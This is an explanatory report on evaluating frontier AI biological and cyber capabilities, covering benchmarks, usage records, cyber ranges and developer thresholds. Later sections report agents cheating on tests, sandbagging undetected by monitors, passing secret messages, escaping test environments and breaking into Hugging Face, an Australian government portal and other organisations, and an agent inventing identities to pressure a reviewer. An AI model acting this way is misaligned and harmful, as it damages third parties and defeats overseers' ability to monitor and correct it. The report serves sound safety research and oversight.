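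The Institute checked some of this against what people can do. Non-experts who used a model to write a procedure for a virology task had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). In its laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weak evidence about the model's contribution, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work. Active Site found no significant link among its own volunteers.

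Models did less well when they had to complete a whole task. The Institute found that they could retrieve the components for a computer-based DNA design task but struggled to finish the design, for example because they put the components in the wrong order.

Newer benchmarks are designed to test this kind of longer work. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents tasks in which a model must interpret incomplete evidence, design experiments and decide what to do next. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that 173 scientists wrote the 750 tasks, each with about 25 marking criteria. GPT-5.5, which beat every virologist on another test, passed 25.7% of the tasks. GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI built for the life sciences, passed 36.1%. OpenAI built the benchmark and also uses it to promote its own model. Without a score for human scientists, the results do not show that GPT-5.5 is worse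 than they are at planning research, but they do show how much an assessment of a model's capability depends on the choice of test.

A few tests use real materials. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard, harmless procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Written questions can't confirm that a model's suggestions work in the lab. However, improving a procedure that already works is different from helping a beginner complete one.

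### When a low score could rule out danger

When models scored well below experts on benchmarks, their scores supported the conclusion that they were probably not dangerous, because a model able to guide someone through dangerous work should also be able to answer questions about ordinary laboratory problems. High scores don't show that a model is dangerous, since it may answer the questions well and still be unable to guide anyone through months of practical work.

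Failing a benchmark can be stronger evidence that a model is harmless than passing is that it is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the benchmark 95% of the time, and a harmless one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 32%. If models in general then improve, so that harmless ones pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to about 21%.

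In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released from late 2022 to April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the virology test rose more than fourfold over that period. Ho and Berg found that scores on most of the published multiple-choice biology tests were already close to the maximum by mid-2025.

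Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, looked at single tasks instead of whole tests. They used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from the same set of answers. In its common form, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly is

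P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The information a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of being right. At a 99% chance, the question provides about a twenty-fifth as much.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information about current models, though a set of hard tasks still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that they think bear on real-world risks. Overall scores may therefore have flattened near the top just as models were improving at the most important tasks, and averaging over the whole test could hide that improvement.

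In two stages, Anthropic lost low scores as evidence that its models were safe. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that improving results meant it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It was still confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That confidence had weakened by June 2026, when Anthropic judged in a system card that Claude Mythos 5 could not substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

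Benchmarks had little influence on the September determination. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, emphasizes that Anthropic relied heavily on tests that people had to run, such as the trials with trained biologists. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had not added an automated test for this higher level of danger since May.

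### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight leading developers had published about their biological tests by June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Part of their argument concerns benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They regard a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they consider a good score highly ambiguous because these tests almost always leave out the complications of real work.

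Ho and Berg also object that developers reveal too little about the other tests to interpret the results. One of their examples is a trial in which Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a weapon. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That score was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Ho and Berg could find nothing published by four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) about whether those companies tested for biological risk.

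Developers have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all of it, and a later comparison supports them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard with 23 items. At least one report met 16 of the items in full or in part, but the reporting on most tests fell well short of that. For example, OpenAI's report of o3's results on the error-spotting questions from LAB-Bench met 11 of the 20 items that applied. If one developer can publish an item safely, another needs a specific reason to omit it.

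The third objection is that written tests don't measure the physical obstacles. Some sceptics about AI and biological weapons emphasise manual skill, and others emphasise laboratories and equipment, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that the tests barely address either point, but they don't find the sceptics fully persuasive. They note that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

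Ho and Berg thought that answering the sceptics would probably take laboratory trials, though even those might not fully settle the matter. The Active Site trial has since provided a first check, in which models that outscored virologists on written tests made little measurable difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. This result supports Ho and Berg's caution about inferring uplift from benchmark scores, at least for the models of 2025.

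### Why a high score can still justify precaution

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Weak evidence that a model is dangerous does not show that it is safe, and the possible harm is very large.

Using the same invented numbers, suppose the developer would want extra safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. At the starting estimate of 20%, it would already want them. A pass leaves them in place, and only a fail, which lowers the chance to 2%, would justify leaving them off. On this view, safeguards are the default for a capable new model, and they stay after a high score even if the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

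The drawbacks of this reasoning grow over time. If every new model passes, the safeguards become permanent whatever the true risk, and they restrict biologists doing legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and described the decision as "an abundance of caution" in the face of uncertain evidence. Precaution is a sensible response to an ambiguous score, but without better evidence developers can neither relax the restrictions nor show that they are strict enough, so they have a strong reason to pay for that evidence.

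### Why a score may be too low

Even the old argument from low scores assumed that the test drew out the model's full ability. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do. Results depend heavily on the quality of the software that testers give a model to search, run programs or divide a job into steps. On a standard set of programming tasks in late 2024, the best outside software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the invented example, if a dangerous model would fail a badly run test 30% of the time instead of 5%, a fail would leave a 13% chance of danger instead of 2%. The developer would then still need its safeguards.

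Refusals also make scores hard to interpret, because a model may know the answer to a question it declines. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting refusals as mistakes would understate what these models know, so SecureBio also scores models on only the questions they answered. By that measure, both models beat GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing. But the questions a model answers may not be typical of the whole test, so a ranking based on a tenth of them is not very reliable. On some of SecureBio's longer computer-based tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that there were too few results to draw conclusions from.

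A model may also recognize signs that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute cites research showing that models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this ability limits what OpenAI can learn from testing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Recognizing a test doesn't by itself lower a score, but a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could do so without being detected by OpenAI's monitors. As of its December 2025 report, the Institute had not seen any model sandbag without instructions.

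Testers can reduce some of these problems by questioning the model at length. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours doing this with GPT-5.5. In one exchange, they described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. The match is hard to explain as recall from its training data. But this is only one exchange, and experts' impressions are difficult to compare across models.

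### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in tests, while usage records (the requests, replies and account details that a company can inspect) show what people try to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence about the possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

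The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers and other outputs.

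In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models restricted the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, and that the project was at a very early stage.

The third case took about an hour. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on another group of viruses, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters did not block the request. The same knowledge could also help someone preserve or strengthen one.

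The last two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for improving them. The goal was new medicines such as painkillers, but the catalogue also included molecules that could cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

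This evidence does not show what the scientists intended. They hid their locations, but anyone in those countries has to do that to use Claude for any purpose. The vague progress reports are more worrying, though a researcher might be protecting unpublished results or following a sponsor's secrecy rules. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It adds that they might not know the purpose of their work, as happened in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

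Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* overstated Anthropic's claim by describing the cases as examples of models "being used to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had said only that the work could support such development. The same article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Bettelheim and Owens (2026) kept closer to the evidence in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, which describes five potential instances.

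The usage records are just as inconclusive about outcomes, because they contain conversations, not experiments. Anthropic inferred from the documents Claude edited that the first project had gone beyond a proposal, and from the labels on data files that the second researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. It could not see whether any experiment worked. In the first case, the platform also sent requests to other companies' models, so Anthropic saw only part of the conversations.

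The records also have no comparison group, so they cannot show what these trained scientists would have done without Claude. Writing a grant application in an hour surely saves time, but that doesn't show that Claude made possible an experiment the team could not otherwise have done. Anthropic's statement that the uplift in the second case was limited is likewise its own reading of the messages. Outsiders can't check its account because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists.

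The five cases do not show how common such research is, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones. Anthropic also reports that a search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers regularly get around its access controls to do work with possible military uses, but not as evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

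That narrower conclusion is well supported, and no benchmark could have established it. In these cases, some of the people seeking help were professional scientists, but Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so the two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

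Usage records are available only when a model runs on a company's own servers and the company keeps the data. Some of the traffic in the first case went through a service that stored no content. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer has no records of that use to search.

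## How is the ability to attack computer systems tested, and what have real incidents added?

Cyber tests can come much closer to the feared event than biology tests can. In November 2026, OpenAI's newest model broke into the hardest simulated network of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on every attempt. By then, AI agents had also entered the systems of several real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

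### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The designer plants a weakness, and the model has to exploit it to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. Marking is easy, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

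Solving a short puzzle shows that a model has one particular skill. AISI points out that a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. Suppose an attack had 32 steps and a model succeeded at each one 95% of the time. It would complete about 19% of its attacks with one try at each step (0.95³²), and about 92% with two. Noticing a failure and trying again can therefore matter more than skill at any one step, and a short puzzle gives little information about whether a model can do this.

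Other tests begin with a known software flaw. ExploitBench gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. The test appears in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by NIST, the American standards agency, on a Chinese model. A model that passes could help someone attack organisations that have been slow to install a fix. Passing does not show that the model can find unknown flaws, and its training data may have included the published flaw.

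Testers can also ask a model to look for new flaws in real software. A model can't recall an answer that nobody has written down, so a success is much better evidence of ability. Finding a flaw also creates dangerous knowledge, and the responsible course is to tell the software's owner privately and allow time for a fix. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test of this kind, FrontierCyber, which the company runs on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

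Unexpectedly, the older model did about equally well at all three levels, and the newer one did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. There may have been too few challenges for the differences to mean much, or what is difficult for a human expert may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Either way, the failure on the Elite challenges is less reassuring than the label "Elite" suggests.

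The most realistic laboratory test is a cyber range. In the ranges experts build for AISI, the model must carry out an entire attack, starting from its first access to the network. A pass is good evidence that the model can complete an attack unaided on a similar network. How well this result applies to banks or hospitals depends on how closely the range resembles their networks.

Testers also need to check how a model passed. AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat by using shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution. Cheating inflates the score for the intended skill, but it may also reveal an ability that the testers did not mean to measure.

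### What AISI's ranges have found

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI has since tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and built harder ranges.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
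| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would still finish at least three successes ahead by chance about one time in eight. The Zero Energy result is much more certain. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under those conditions is very probably above 78%.

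The two earlier ranges made attacks easier than they would be against a defended company. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the model already has initial access. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert carried no penalty, so a model could keep trying after repeated failures. In a defended company, a clumsy attempt might alert a security team and end the attack.

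Zero Energy removed some of these advantages. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range follows many recommended defensive practices and has no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

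Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company in some respects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the network was smaller than a typical corporate one and had no security team on duty. An early configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to keep off limits. But the network had no internet connection, so the models could not look anything up or download tools as a real attacker would.

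AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This reasonably describes the models' ability, since better supporting software or more time might have produced faster results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against defended networks. A model that always succeeds when nobody is monitoring the network might succeed much less often against a team that can disconnect a machine as soon as it behaves strangely.

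AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block requests for help with attacks. The results therefore apply to people who steal a model, get round its safeguards or use a developer's own unprotected copy, not to ordinary customers. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to defeat the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but roughly one in twelve still got past this stage, so protection also depends on monitoring accounts and restricting those that look risky.

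Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. That threshold covers carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's later view that both Astra models meet the threshold. In biology, by contrast, developers have mostly acted because they could not show that a model was safe.

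### What a person would gain

All of these figures describe models working alone, so they are relevant to attacks that no human directs. The risk from a criminal who uses a model as a tool depends on uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with the model than without it. A range result is only partial evidence of uplift, and none of these figures comes from a controlled comparison of people attempting cyber tasks with and without AI.

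A success rate close to 100% allows a limited inference about novices. Someone with no training could not break into a network like Zero Energy unaided, but could presumably start the model and wait. If that person had a copy of the model without safeguards, the uplift on this task would be close to the maximum. For a professional attacker who could have broken in anyway, the gain might be mostly in time and money. Nobody can tell how large that gain is without measuring how professionals do on the same network.

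Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk, and that evaluators should assess the whole system, including the software around the model. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that stands to gain from high estimates of the threat, but this point agrees with AISI's findings on supporting software.

### The espionage report of November 2025

The best-known early claim of a largely automated attack came from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Booz Allen's report treats this as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

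Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. It did not name the victims, and it left out the technical traces that would have let other defenders recognise the same attackers on their own networks. The percentage of work that was automated is also hard to interpret, because ordinary attack software has long carried out most of the individual actions in an intrusion. That percentage can therefore be high even when people make every important decision.

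The report has the same weakness as Anthropic's later biology cases, because it rests on one company's reading of its own records. Anthropic might gain from showing that its model is capable, though it was also admitting that spies had used its product. The incidents of 2026 make the central claim more plausible because they show that models can do this kind of work, but they do not confirm how much of it Claude did in that campaign.

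Separate AI-assisted attacks have since also targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to Geo News. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from polishing a deceptive email to running the whole intrusion, so these reports add little evidence about how autonomous the attacks were.

### Agents that attacked real organisations

The incidents that companies began to disclose in July 2026 were different because they involved no human attacker. The agents went beyond the tests or other tasks that their developers had set.

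OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious incident, in which several models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

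The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had previously solved. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but those that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers. Most already had the right flag but believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

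OpenAI had earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have made this behavior worse by accidentally rewarding agents for probing their surroundings. OpenAI's own analysis supports this. It found that attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the tools became more common over one training run.

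In the same period, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system. It was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it got into a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal held private information but that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. The government learned of the breach almost three months later, and OpenAI apologised for the delay. The case suggests that agents can enter systems without authorisation even when they have not been told to practise hacking.

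OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three intrusions it announced on 30 July. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left them connected. In one case, four test runs attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model put harmful software online, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, the model examined roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one.

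The three Claude models behaved differently when they met signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because it reasoned that a system date of 2026 must be fake. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. These cases are only weak evidence that newer models respond better to such signs, because each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic itself warns that they were not a controlled comparison.

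AISI had an incident of its own in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge, in 10 of which agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to put pressure on the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

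### How much the incidents prove

The companies are unlikely to have staged or exaggerated these events to advertise their models, though some commentators asked whether they had, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. The Australian prime minister disclosed the breach in Australia, and a government institute that has no products to sell reported very similar behaviour. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the models' conduct in the OpenAI incident. This evidence is far better than the evidence for the espionage report, which was mostly Anthropic's word. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit of November 2026, lists further attacks, but these are allegations.

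The incidents show that AI agents can break into real organisations without a human directing them to, since one well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen. How often it happens is less clear, because the available rates differ enormously. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is nearly two thousand times as frequent.

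Most of that gap probably reflects differences in what was counted and how the runs were set up. Anthropic counted only runs that gained access to someone's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's agents all had open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The model also made a difference. If no run mixed the two models, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These figures are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent: agents in later runs reused what an earlier one had left behind.

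None of these numbers can be applied to ordinary use, because the tests ran without safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. It also calculates that its existing monitoring, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI's own reconstruction, made when it already knew what to look for. They suggest that the danger was greatest inside the laboratories, where developers run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

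The damage was also much less than the disasters people fear most, such as a long failure of a power grid or a hospital system. The agents stole login details and some private data, and they created a great deal of work for security staff. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to destroy anything. The incidents also do not show that these models could have caused a disaster, because getting into a company's servers is only one step towards shutting down a physical system, and the models may not be able to manage the others.

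### What the ranges had predicted

By the spring of 2026, tests on the ranges had shown that Mythos Preview could take over a small undefended network once it had initial access. Anthropic's three incidents mostly involved simple weaknesses, such as poor passwords. They were roughly what one would have expected from that result, except that the models also had to gain initial access themselves.

The attack on Hugging Face showed more ability than the cyber range results available at the time. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in the systems of two technology companies. The model mainly responsible, an internal one, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the intrusion and later failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. Scale is only a rough guide to ability, and the internal model was never tested on that range. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's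 failures there did not mean that models of its generation were unable to break into a real technology company.

A cyber range offers a single target, whereas an agent on the open internet can keep looking until it finds a system with weak defences. If a model has a one in 9,000 chance of breaking into any given system, and each attempt is independent, then trying 9,000 systems, as many as Anthropic's research model examined, gives it about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. A model's failure on a well-built range is therefore good evidence that it would fail against organisations as careful as the range's designers, but poor evidence that it would fail against the weakest organisation online.

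The agents at OpenAI also shared their findings, divided up tasks and continued where others had stopped, using a very large amount of computing power. Ten separate attempts at a cyber range do not measure what such a group can do.

Real defenders, whom the ranges were criticised for leaving out, were not always an obstacle. Hugging Face evidently detected its intruders, and a human reviewer stopped the worst of AISI's agents. But Claude models entered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. These cases will overrepresent poor defences because the attacks succeeded, but they suggest that a range without defenders is a reasonable model of some real networks.

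Tests on cyber ranges could not have predicted that agents would attack outsiders without being asked. On a range, the model is told to break in, so the result shows whether it can. The result does not show whether the model will break in when its task is only to solve a puzzle or look up spending on medicines. Risk depends on both ability and behaviour, but before July 2026 most cyber testing measured ability and assumed that agents would stay within their task.

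The incidents have also made realistic testing harder to justify. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. It now monitors tests while they run and controls internet access much more tightly. It had originally allowed that access because a real attacker would have it, so the safer tests may capture slightly less of what a model could do in a real attack.

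## How do developers decide that a dangerous capability has been reached?

Someone has to judge whether scores from trials, benchmarks and cyber ranges mean that a model has a dangerous ability, because the scores alone do not settle whether a company should release it, or with what protections. The leading developers make this judgement under frameworks they wrote themselves, which describe the dangerous abilities in advance and list the protections each one requires. Companies have often added protections while still unsure whether a model had such an ability. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger, then released the model two days later.

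### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out capability thresholds as written descriptions of what a model can do. For biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have the ability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower research, such as a laboratory study. The group also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top management can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process.

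OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how well the tests worked, so no single score decides the matter. Low scores still carry more weight than high ones, because if a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks the ability and stop there. This approach suits benchmarks, which are better at showing that a model is harmless than that it is dangerous, but it fails if a model hides what it can do. If testers suspect hiding, OpenAI tells them either to overcome it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

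OpenAI requires a model at High to have safeguards against misuse before release and security against theft. At "Critical", the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development. In 2025 it had not yet written the standards for Critical safeguards, and it committed to halt further development of any Critical model until it had written them.

Anthropic used to work in a similar way, with fixed packages of protections called AI Safety Levels. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. The policy describes the capability in advance but sets no test result that would settle whether a model has it, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine this.

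The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic had previously said it would follow some of these recommendations whatever its competitors did. It now commits unconditionally to a shorter list, which includes keeping its existing protections on models that reach its biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but crossing a threshold now commits the company to less than it once did.

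Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. "The appropriate governance function" makes the final decision, but the framework does not identify it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the governance section thin and objects that the company relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI name their decision-makers, but those people are also responsible for their company's revenue.

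### What each company counts as dangerous

The three sets of thresholds look alike at first, but the wording differs in ways that could change a decision.

| Company | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High: automates complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
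| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its definition of a dangerous capability level. To decide whether a model has reached that level, the company's staff must estimate how many people would try an attack and how much damage would follow, as well as assess what the model can do. Laboratory trials cannot measure the number of attempts or the resulting damage. Anthropic and OpenAI define most of their thresholds by ability, which is easier to test, and estimate harm later, when they decide on safeguards.

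The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic with the best AI models of 2023. A model that matched a good 2023 chatbot would add nothing by Anthropic's measure but might add something by the other two.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most detailed. It covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The imagined attackers have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide them. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace such a specialist from the weapon's design to its use.

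Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is harder to explain, since one of its models was the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company. Anthropic can still restrict a model's cyber abilities, and it has a separate threshold for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. But there is no written level of cyber ability that outsiders can hold it to.

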